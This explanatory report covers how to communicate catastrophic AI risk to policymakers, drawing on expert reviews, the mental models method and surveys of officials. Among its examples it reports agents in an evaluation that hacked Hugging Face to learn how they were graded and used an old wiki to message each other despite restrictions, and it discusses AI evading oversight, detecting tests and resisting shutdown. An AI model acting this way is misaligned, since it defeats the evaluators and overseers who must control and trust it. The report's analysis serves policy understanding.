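# Communicating Catastrophic AI Risk to Policymakers Without Distortion or Alarm Fatigue

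## What has to be communicated, to whom, and how it goes wrong

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death, lasting social collapse or human extinction. In 2023 a group of AI scientists and the chief executives of leading AI companies declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that other experts find such an outcome implausible. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the report. Officials (legislators, ministers, civil servants, regulators and their staff) have to decide what to do while the experts disagree. Few have time to read the research, so they rely on what others tell them about it.

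The word "catastrophic" can mislead policymakers because studies define it differently. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global political order as examples, and treats existential risk, which threatens humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, sets a lower threshold of more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or something like the collapse of democratic norms. A single large hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage. The experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks, assuming that nobody takes new precautions. An official who hears only "catastrophic" and "10%" may well mistake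 these estimates for odds of extinction.

### Three routes

In deliberate misuse, a person, group or state uses a capable AI system to build a weapon or carry out an attack that they previously could not. In Chin's biological scenario, a developer releases a design tool, and an attacker uses it to help design a pathogen, then produces and releases it. Researchers dispute how much language models help with these steps. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies put extra safeguards on new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This is a weaker finding than showing that the models would help, and the difference is easy to lose in a briefing. A cyberattack needs no laboratory, and its harm depends mostly on the target. An attack on a power grid, for example, can affect everything that runs on electricity.

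Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. According to Bengio and colleagues, this would happen if a system had the ability to escape oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to do lasting harm before anyone regained control. They judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities. The date matters because they also reported that the length of tasks AI agents could complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

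The evidence on this route is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and called the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Most of the studies used artificial settings, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. Three of the paper's six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so the cautious verdict is somewhat more credible.

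The two reviews disagree about one property, situational awareness, which includes detecting that a prompt is a test. Bengio and colleagues found that leading models were starting to show it reliably. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for it "weakly implausible", partly because a model may only have memorised facts about itself. An official doesn't need to settle this disagreement but should know that it exists.

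The third route is gradual erosion of human control. Firms, governments and cultural institutions would replace people with AI, one reasonable-looking step at a time, until people no longer had the leverage to get what they needed from any of them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on changing the rules. This could happen without AI rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable. It does require AI to keep improving, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

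A briefer can show some routes to catastrophe more concretely than others. Misuse has a perpetrator and historical precedents, while gradual erosion has no single event to point to. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover usually leave out the physical steps by which the catastrophe would happen. A sceptical official is likely to ask about those steps first.

### The people who have to decide

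The best description of lawmakers' working conditions is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), an advocate's account of briefing UK parliamentarians for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A member of the House of Commons typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords had none. A briefing lasted about 45 minutes and might be the only time that year anyone in the office thought about the subject.

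Policymakers also have several different concerns about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes an April 2026 roundtable in the US House of Representatives where one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about pornographic deepfakes, and a third that an AI system might block lethal military action on moral grounds. Fears of destruction also came up. A warning about catastrophe competes for attention with these other concerns and with routine business unrelated to AI, such as bus timetables.

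An official's job determines what they can do with a warning. Suppose a government laboratory reports that a model due for release next month gives novices real help in making a pathogen.

- A legislator can question the minister, call the company to a hearing, or propose a law, but probably cannot stop next month's release. Formal letters are another tool: IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes one from Senator Josh Hawley with 16 questions about an incident at OpenAI.
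- A minister can use whatever emergency or licensing powers the law provides, press the company to wait, find money, and call other governments.
- A civil servant drafts the options from which the minister will choose, commissions further tests and writes the guidance. An option that no civil servant has worked out is rarely available when the minister needs it.
- A security official can find out whether any known group is looking for this kind of help, warn the minister about it, and advise on protecting likely targets.

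A legislator mainly needs to know what the law fails to cover, while a minister needs to know how long a decision can wait. A briefing written for "policymakers" in general is likely to give neither of them enough of the information they need.

### Four failures

A warning can reach an official and still fail in four recurring ways. Communicators need to distinguish these failures because they call for different remedies.

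| Failure | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | The likelihood, mechanism, conditions or uncertainty changes between what the evidence says and what the official takes from it. | A laboratory cannot rule out that a model helps novices; the minister tells colleagues that the model can build a bioweapon. |
| Dismissal | The official sets the warning aside without weighing the evidence for it. | A committee chair hears "extinction", makes a joke about films and moves to the next item. |
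| Overreaction | The response costs far more than the risk could reasonably justify on what people knew at the time. | After one alarming test of a chatbot, a health ministry switches off every AI tool in its hospitals, including the ones that read scans well. |
| Alarm fatigue | Officials respond more weakly to a new warning because of the number or the failure of earlier ones. | A staffer files the year's fifth "last chance" letter unread, and the fifth is the one with new test results. |

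The table excludes disagreement because an official who looks at the evidence and concludes that the risk is small has not dismissed it. One parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it. That may be wrong about how boards behave, but it is a reason that a briefer can discuss. A staffer's remark that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes" is closer to dismissal.

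Fixing one failure can easily cause another. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a later account by García Martínez, reports that when ControlAI showed its draft campaign statement to staffers and MPs, they said nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". A milder word was the obvious fix and might have prevented some dismissal, but it would have distorted the message, because the scientists had warned about extinction. ControlAI kept the word, and by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement. But the same statement also contains the line "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security", with no "could" and no hint that experts disagree. The line is easier to remember than an accurate one would be, but it overstates how certain the threat is.

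Sharpening a message can also make later warnings less credible. If each briefing announces the last chance to act, an official who has seen nothing happen after the first three has some reason to discount the fourth. Times Higher Education's *Unvarnished truths bridge divides. But where can you get them?*, an essay from the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, describes the urge to "strengthen" a text or cut its uncertainty for clarity, in science and the media as much as in politics. But caveats make a document longer, and an office with three staff may not finish it.

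There is a similar trade-off between dismissal and overreaction. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A briefer who worries about only one of these errors will push officials towards the other.

### Informing and persuading

A briefing has succeeded when the official can state the mechanism, the range of expert opinion, the main uncertainty and the decision at stake. A legislator's aide who had understood a briefing on loss of control might say something like this a week later (the aide and the amendment are invented):

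> The worry is that a company builds a system that can hide what it's doing and work alone for a long time, and then connects it to something important. Some experts think that could end in extinction, while others think it will never get that far or that monitoring would catch it. Lab tests show parts of the behaviour, but nobody knows how well they predict real use. We have to decide by March whether to back the amendment on outside testing.

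The aide could go on to recommend a vote either way.

Persuasion instead aims to bring the official to favour a particular policy, and its natural measures are signatures and votes. García Martínez reports that one in three of the lawmakers in the first round of briefings agreed to support the campaign, and treats a public stance as a verifiable signal that a lawmaker understands the issue. It is reasonable to look at actions, because parliamentarians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. But a signature is a weak test of understanding, because the ControlAI statement joins a claim about risk to a demand for binding regulation. A lawmaker who understands the risk but thinks regulation would backfire cannot sign it, while one who has long wanted to regulate technology companies can sign without following the argument.

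Signatures do measure political movement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes how 11 MPs, at least two of them signatories, co-sponsored an amendment on statutory powers over catastrophic AI risk. The campaign wanted this kind of result, but an observer can learn little from it about what the 11 understood.

Specialists in risk communication have argued over these two aims for decades. *Risk Perception and Communication, Plugged‐In*, a review of fifty years of the field, finds that researchers mostly recommend dialogue, while practitioners and those who pay them still tend to see the job as correcting or persuading the public. The aims also overlap in practice. In *Risk Communication as Government Agency Organizational Practice*, nearly all the interviewees (22) gave educational goals and 13 spoke of influencing action, but the educational goals included influencing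 attitudes.

One reason to inform policymakers rather than persuade them is trust. The Winton Centre's guidance on COVID-19, which The Communication Initiative summarises, begins with the rule "Inform, not persuade" and asks communicators to be open about their motives. In experiments described in the same summary, readers found balanced messages no less trustworthy than persuasive ones, and often more so. Those readers were not officials, so the result applies only loosely to policymakers. The other reason is that well-informed people can still disagree about what to do, as *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding* points out for climate change. How much to give up now to guard against an uncertain disaster later is a political judgement, and an adviser who tilts the evidence takes part of that judgement away from elected officials.

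Advocates reply that when the danger is near, informing without urging action is itself a failure. A flood forecaster who gives the mayor the odds of a breach but doesn't mention evacuation has not done the job. To someone who believes the extinction risk is real, a carefully neutral briefing can look like concealment. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask what could be done, since awareness alone was no use. Declining to urge action also leaves the persuading to others. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for four technology companies in the United States in 2024, and *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) describes most decision-makers as "still in the dark" about extinction risk.

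Much of this is right, and it is why the standard of success should include the decision at stake. But the flood comparison fails when it comes to the remedy. The forecaster and the mayor agree that leaving the valley helps, while people who take catastrophic AI risk seriously ask officials for quite different things. ControlAI wants a prohibition on superintelligence. Uuk and colleagues want sustained investment in testing, and warn against both "short-term alarm" and dismissal. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing booklet for US policymakers, the Federation of American Scientists asks first for more technical expertise inside government. An official persuaded by one of these groups may never have heard the other two proposals.

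A briefer can still make recommendations, provided that the official can tell them apart from the evidence. The Federation's booklet separates the two fairly well. It sets out three rival views of AI (hype, a powerful but normal technology, a path to superintelligence), then suggests questions for officials to ask anyone advocating a policy, and keeps its own proposals for a later section. The questions include what evidence would change the advocate's mind and whether that evidence is likely to arrive before it is too late to act.

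## Comparing expert and official understanding: the mental models method

A briefer who wants to inform an official needs to know what the official already believes. Repeating what the official knows wastes a short meeting, and a new fact can mislead someone who misunderstands how the danger works. Psychologists use the term "mental model" for a person's working picture of what causes a risk, how it unfolds and what could prevent it. In the 1990s, engineers and psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University developed a way to study mental models and write for the people who hold them. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues turned the method into a manual, *Risk Communication* (2002), which they ask readers to treat as "a field guide rather than a cookbook". Researchers have since applied the method to dozens of subjects, and *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications* (Mayer and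 Bruine de Bruin, 2014) adapts it to emerging technologies.

### How the method works

The mental models method starts from a decision someone has to make. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff, one of the method's inventors, recommend asking audience members about their goals and options before asking scientists what they know. Otherwise the message fills up with whatever interests the scientists.

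The researchers then draw the expert model, a diagram of what specialists collectively know about the risk, with their disagreements marked. It is an influence diagram, a chart of factors joined by arrows. An arrow from one factor to another means that knowing the first should change your prediction of the second. In a diagram for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer, one arrow might run from cracks in the foundations to the amount of gas in the living room, and another from that amount to cancer.

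The next step is to hold open-ended interviews with members of the audience. In *Mental Models Interviews*, the book's chapter on this step, Morgan and colleagues recommend nearly finishing the diagram before writing the questions, because it guides the choice of topics. But the interviewer should get people talking while imposing as few of other people's ideas and terms as possible. "How does radon get in through the cracks?" would be a bad question because it tells people that radon enters through cracks.

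Interviews show which beliefs exist but not how common they are, so the researchers then run a confirmatory survey on a larger sample. They use the results to separate misunderstandings common enough to deserve a paragraph from those that only one interviewee held.

The researchers can now compare the two models and draft a message that fills the gaps. Sometimes the gap is in the expert model. When farmers in Kenya were rejecting a chemical dip that would have disinfected poultry carcasses, researchers used a mental models study to learn why. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the experts had not known that consumers feared the chemicals and didn't want to buy dipped birds. A leaflet about bacteria would not have addressed that fear, and the researchers would have had to add consumers to their diagram before drafting a message.

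Before the message goes out, people from the audience read the draft and say what they are thinking as they read. This "think-aloud" test reveals sentences that readers understand differently from what the experts meant, information they looked for and couldn't find, and passages that have the wrong tone. The writers then revise the draft and test it again.

### What the radon interviews revealed

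The radon researchers expected to find people who knew too little about the gas. They were surprised to find that many also assumed radon contaminated a house for good, like the chemicals buried at toxic waste sites in the US government's Superfund clean-up programme. In fact, a householder can usually fix the problem fairly easily.

Someone who thinks the contamination is permanent has little reason to test the house, since the test can only bring bad news about a home they may never be able to sell. More statistics on lung cancer might frighten such a reader without giving them any reason to act. A leaflet needed to say plainly that the problem can be fixed, which experts could easily leave out because it was obvious to them.

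In 1994 the inventors of the method published two tests of the radon brochures they had written this way. In one, they compared the structure of the text with that of existing brochures. In the other, they randomly assigned readers to brochures, had some think aloud, and then asked factual questions that allowed answers such as "maybe true" and "don't know". These answers help distinguish readers who are confidently wrong from those who are only unsure, and the two groups need different texts. Both tests favoured the new brochures on at least some measures, though the inventors were testing their own method.

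### The evidence that it works

The fullest assessment of the method, *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, reviewed studies published up to early 2014 and found over 100 papers that used it. The researchers wrote and tested a message in only 12 of these. In the other 90 or so, they stopped after drawing diagrams and interviewing people.

All 12 studies reported a benefit on at least one measure, usually knowledge. This is encouraging, but the evidence has limits. The review's abstract says all 12 tested messages against a control, but its results show that only eight did. Only five assigned people to messages at random, and only four, including one on workplace chemicals, tested the message on its intended audience. Studies that find no effect are also less likely to be published. The method's inventors helped write seven of the 12 studies, although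 their results were no more favorable than those of other researchers.

Fair comparison is also hard because the same researchers usually write both the message and the quiz, so the quiz may cover points that the rival leaflet never mentions. One trial with young women avoided this problem. It tested an hour-long video about sexually transmitted disease, made with the method, against a book containing the same information and against a brochure. Women in the comparison groups were twice as likely to have a disease diagnosed in the following months. That is impressive for a health campaign, though the video format may explain some of it. But the video taught no more than the book or the brochure, and this is the result that matters to a briefer who wants officials to understand something.

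The audiences in the review also do not much resemble officials. They include electronics workers, dry cleaners and the residents of a Mexican town who received a comic book about carbon monoxide. We also don't know whether the full procedure works better than a simpler one, such as showing a draft to six parliamentary aides and rewriting it, because the studies rarely describe how the leaflets used for comparison were produced. The interviews are easier to justify than the whole procedure because they have repeatedly turned up beliefs that experts did not know about. A briefer can use that information whether or not the final leaflet works better than the alternatives.

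### An example: loss of control

Suppose a parliamentary committee must decide whether companies should submit powerful AI models to outside testing before release. Its members need some idea of how people could lose control of an AI system and where testing would make a difference.

Chin has drawn step-by-step pathways that can serve as raw material for an influence diagram. In the one for sudden loss of control, a superintelligent system creates bioweapons, builds drones and wipes out humanity. In the gradual one, AI takes over people's jobs until they can no longer afford to live. Chin based the sudden pathway on a work of fiction, and neither pathway includes probabilities. Each also follows a single sequence of events. An influence diagram has to cover many, so the person drawing it has to work out which factors would change the outcome.

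Six factors are enough for a first version. Capability is what the system can do without help. Training goals are what the training rewards and what the system pursues as a result. Incentives are the commercial and national pressures on the developer. Deployment covers where people use the system and what it can reach, such as networks, money or machinery. Oversight is testing and monitoring, and response is what people do once they notice a problem.

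| Arrow | Why knowing one helps to predict the other |
|---|---|
| Incentives → deployment | A company that fears its rivals may release a system sooner and give it more access. |
| Incentives → oversight | The same fear affects how much testing the company pays for and how long it waits for results. |
| Capability → deployment | People give more access to a system that can do more, and the system may be able to obtain access itself. |
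| Capability → oversight | A more capable system may be better at hiding what it does, but people can also use it to monitor other systems. |
| Training goals → loss of control | A system may pursue something that its makers did not intend. |
| Deployment → loss of control | A system connected to a power grid can do more damage than one in a sealed test. |
| Oversight → response | People can only respond to what they notice. |
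| Response → loss of control | Shutting down or isolating the system restores control, or comes too late. |

Outside testing mainly affects oversight, which in turn affects the response. Testing could also delay deployment. A committee member who can trace those connections understands what the proposal is supposed to do, whether or not they support it.

The interviews come next. "How worried are you that a misaligned model will evade oversight?" would be a poor start, since it hands the official three ideas they may never have had. These questions give less away:

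- "When people talk about losing control of an AI system, what do you picture happening?" An official might describe a criminal using AI, which is misuse, or a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers. Either answer would suggest that training goals are missing from the official's picture. Someone who thinks that programmers write a system's aims in line by line has no reason to expect unintended ones.
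- "How does a company decide that a new system is ready to release?" This could reveal a belief that some regulator must approve the system first, as with medicines. It could also bring up the view of the parliamentarian, quoted by García Martínez, who expected the board to stop anything too dangerous. Both answers leave out incentives.
- "Suppose the company notices the system doing something it was told not to do. What happens then?" An official may assume that the company has to tell the government, or that a minister can order a shutdown. This question could also expose gaps on the experts' side. A civil servant may know about a contract clause or an emergency power that no AI researcher had thought to put under "response".

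If the survey then shows that half the committee's staff wrongly believe a regulator has approval power, the briefing should correct that belief before covering deceptive models.

### No agreed expert model

A serious objection to using the method for AI is that it assumes the expert model is more accurate than the audience's. That assumption is reasonable for radon, because specialists agree about how the gas enters a house and how to remove it, but AI specialists have no comparable agreement.

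*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 35% agreed with almost the same statement as "people could always switch off a misbehaving system." If a committee clerk expressed this belief in an interview, it would look like a misconception for the briefing to correct when compared with a diagram by AI safety researchers. The clerk may be wrong, but a briefer who treats the belief as simple ignorance has taken a side in a dispute between experts.

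Field found that the experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave an average rating of 1.3 to the claim that people can turn these systems off, compared with 2.9 for academics. Still, 77% of the whole sample said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

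These percentages are rough because only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and roughly ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers. The views are also becoming dated. For example, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, defined in the survey as AI better at science than the best human scientists, was too far away to worry about. Field warns that results from even a few years ago may no longer hold.

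Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of participants knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The abstract wrongly says that only 21% "had heard of" it, an error that briefers could repeat if they don't check the full paper. Experts who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the cause could run the other way, since people who worry about a danger read more about it. Field also had participants read one of four short passages, three of them warnings, and found no clear change in their views. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result gives little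 support to the idea that sceptics only need the vocabulary explained.

### Where the experts part ways

A useful diagram of expert understanding requires some agreement among experts, and *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found that their disagreement about AI risk is limited. The paper used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, and the premises behind each, from the Lex Fridman Podcast, which has interviewed many AI researchers and executives. Of these conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk. It then used the models to pair optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and look for the "root" disputes, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

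Of the root disputes about existential risk, 40% were about what causes what and 26% were about forecasts. Another 19% were about current facts, half the share one would expect given how often the speakers cited facts. Values made up 11%, and most of the rest concerned definitions.

In one of the pairs, for example, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks the dangers are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks lasting control of superintelligence is impossible. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI the way spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares guaranteed safety to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether progress will be gradual enough for safety work to keep up, and about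 whether people could recover from a serious failure.

Guests on one podcast are not a cross-section of experts, and they may have reasons they don't give in an interview. Language models also did most of the sorting of disputes into types, though two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Koçak and colleagues add that an earlier project, in which opposing experts worked through their differences for months, also found that the disagreement came from differing views about causes and forecasts rather than morals.

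A briefer can mark a dispute about causes on the arrow between two factors, and can often leave the factors themselves unchanged. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, has a good example. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and expect it to change society over decades, as electricity did. Yet they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, and they describe the worry about losing control as a chain in which capability may lead to power, and power may lead to loss of control.

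People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can break the first link, so they try to make powerful systems safe through alignment, which means getting AI to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather break that link by preventing AI systems from acquiring that much power. They would give each system only the access its task requires, audit it, and add automatic cut-offs. The two camps could agree on the same diagram and still disagree about where to intervene.

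The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that control without alignment is not enough. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents later got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Other agents used an old wiki to exchange messages despite restrictions on doing so. Many AI safety researchers see these incidents as a crisis of alignment, while Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between those researchers and cybersecurity specialists. The incidents strengthen the pessimists' case on one point, because capable systems gained access by getting around limits that people had set, but they don't settle whether better containment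 would have stopped the agents.

### Drawing the disputes

The diagram can show all this with two kinds of arrow. A solid arrow means the main camps accept the connection. A dashed arrow means they disagree about whether it exists, which way it works or whether people can break it. The briefer writes both readings next to each dashed arrow, along with the evidence that would help decide between them. In the loss-of-control example, four of the eight arrows are dashed.

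| Dashed arrow | More reassuring reading | More worrying reading | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability → deployment | People can limit what a system reaches, however capable it is. | A capable enough system will obtain access, or people will hand it over. | How often agents get past restrictions, and whether stricter ones hold |
| Capability → oversight | AI improves the detection of deception as well as deception itself. | A system far more capable than its monitors will fool them. | Detection rates as both the systems and their monitors improve |
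| Training goals → loss of control | A system with badly wrong goals would fail in minor jobs long before it got an important one. | A system could behave well until it had enough power to stop. | Behaviour when a system has no sign that anyone is testing it |
| Response → loss of control | People will contain failures and learn from them, as with earlier technologies. | The first serious failure may be the last. | Shutdown drills, although these can't test systems that nobody has built |

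Some dashed arrows also need a condition. Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with contributors to *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress. The two sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, but disagreed about what happens after that. So an arrow can be solid for the systems on sale this year and dashed for much stronger ones. A briefing that leaves out the condition makes the experts seem further apart than they are.

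This changes what counts as a gap in an official's understanding. On a solid arrow, an official can be mistaken, like the staff who believe in a regulator that doesn't exist. On a dashed arrow, the official may hold either reading, and the gap is not knowing that informed people hold the other one, or why they do. The clerk who trusts the off switch needs an explanation of why most safety researchers don't trust it more than he or she needs a correction.

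If disputing a connection were enough to get it dashed, a company could make any inconvenient arrow look doubtful. It is reasonable to ask anyone who wants a line dashed for a mechanism and for the evidence that would change their mind. Each camp should also check the wording of its own reading, because the other camp is likely to summarise it poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another.

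Research may not soon settle the disagreements marked by dashed lines, and it would be a mistake to promise officials that it will. Koçak and colleagues argue that evidence can narrow disputes about causes and forecasts, but that disputes about values need negotiation. However, the experts who spent months on their differences barely changed their views, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the split in worldviews to last.

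Officials often have to decide before then, so they need to know which options depend on a dashed arrow. Confining the most powerful models to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, the same policy concentrates power and makes society less resilient. Spreading AI widely through open models has the opposite problem. Other measures make sense on either reading. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) lists transparency requirements, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as policies that both camps support. The committee considering outside testing could therefore find that much of its decision doesn't depend on who is right about superintelligence, although the power to block a release might.

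## What officials believe about AI risk

Researchers know little about what officials believe. The direct evidence consists of a 2026 survey of American national security practitioners, an older survey of state legislators, 16 interviews, some polling of British MPs, and the impressions of people who brief governments.

### National security practitioners

The most detailed source is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports how 111 practitioners answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most (87%) had worked for the US government, and the group included former under secretaries and retired generals.

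The survey's participants don't represent officials in general. The institute that ran it sent 350 invitations, using its own networks and participants' suggestions, and 93% of those who took part had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who consider AI unimportant had little reason to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also supported the survey. But the full report gives enough detail to check the headlines, and some results are less alarming than the headlines suggest.

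The respondents' median best guess for when AI would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. They typically thought AI far beyond human ability would follow about five years later, although 20 people said this would never happen.

The median respondent put the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. Answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%.

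The 33% is hard to interpret because the same group gave much lower odds of catastrophe. Only 26% saw a chance of 10% or more that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over ten million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. The catastrophe question covered a longer period, so many respondents apparently think AI could operate outside human control without causing mass death. The survey didn't ask what they pictured, but they may have imagined an agent running uncontrolled on a network for a week. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, describes the question as covering AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which is harder to reconcile with a harmless outcome.

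The most quoted result compares respondents' estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 with the highest probability they thought society should accept in return for the benefits of AI leadership. According to the report, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. But only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions, so the 61% is about 34 people. Nine of those 34 chose the same range for both, so they may not have thought the risk exceeded their limit. The other 25, or 45% of the 56, clearly considered the risk too high. A chart heading in the report's appendix nevertheless places "most experts" above their threshold.

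The comparison also covers catastrophe by any route, including deliberate misuse. Nobody asked respondents how much risk of losing control they would tolerate. Yet *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) records that the survey's lead author presented the result at the launch as being about loss of control. The press release also wrongly states that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. That figure was the median probability respondents gave, not the share who expected it to happen. A busy parliamentary aide could easily make the same mistakes.

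The respondents thought their colleagues were behind on AI. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others complained that leaders overestimate what current AI can do and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment. These comments are second-hand, but they suggest that the wider security community is less well informed than the respondents. The survey closed days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so it can't show whether the incident changed anyone's mind.

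### Biological weapons: a belief and a trial

About 25 of the respondents, mostly weapons specialists, answered the section on chemical and biological weapons. Of these, 33% (about eight people) said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, and another 37% expected it to do so within two to three years. Only 12% thought it was unlikely ever to do so.

At the launch, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the figures as 70% for "already" and 33% for the next two to three years, which add up to 103%. The correct 70% combines the people who see the danger now with those who expect it soon, so repeating the launch version would more than double the share who think it has arrived. Mauro quotes a more useful observation from Hopkins, that the security practitioners agreed about this risk more than the people Hopkins usually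 talks to, who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience.

One reason may be that people who have worked in a laboratory know how much can go wrong there. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners get past those difficulties. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no teachers and had to work out which materials they needed. Half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other half had only the internet.

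Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The AI group did get somewhat further through the tasks. 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

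The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence against what the practitioners said, because they answered in 2026, when newer models were available, and more than half of the 70% were making a prediction. AI could also raise the risk by helping trained biologists or state weapons programmes, neither of which the trial covered. Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real difference in the completion rate.

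The trial shows that a model can do well on written biology tests without being much help in the lab. An official who is certain that AI already puts bioweapons within anyone's reach should become less certain after reading about it. Some practitioners had made a similar point, arguing that designing a pathogen matters less than being able to grow, store and spread it.

### Legislators and people who have never heard the argument

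Some US state legislators were already worried about AI before ChatGPT was released. In December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to all 7,355 state legislators they could reach (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026). Of the 129 offices that replied (about 2%), 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern.

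These figures offer little support for action on catastrophic risk, because the questionnaire never mentions catastrophe or loss of control. Its introduction describes AI as something that identifies faces, blocks spam and predicts what people will buy. The legislators were judging particular uses of AI, and on some of these they split by party. For autonomous weapons, 65% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. For self-driving cars, the shares were close, at 28% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans.

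Appraise's *MP survey 2023*, conducted by YouGov, found that 44% of British MPs were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. The technology news site DIGIT reports that in another YouGov poll for Appraise, 67% of MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, and 46% with AI deciding credit scores and insurance premiums.

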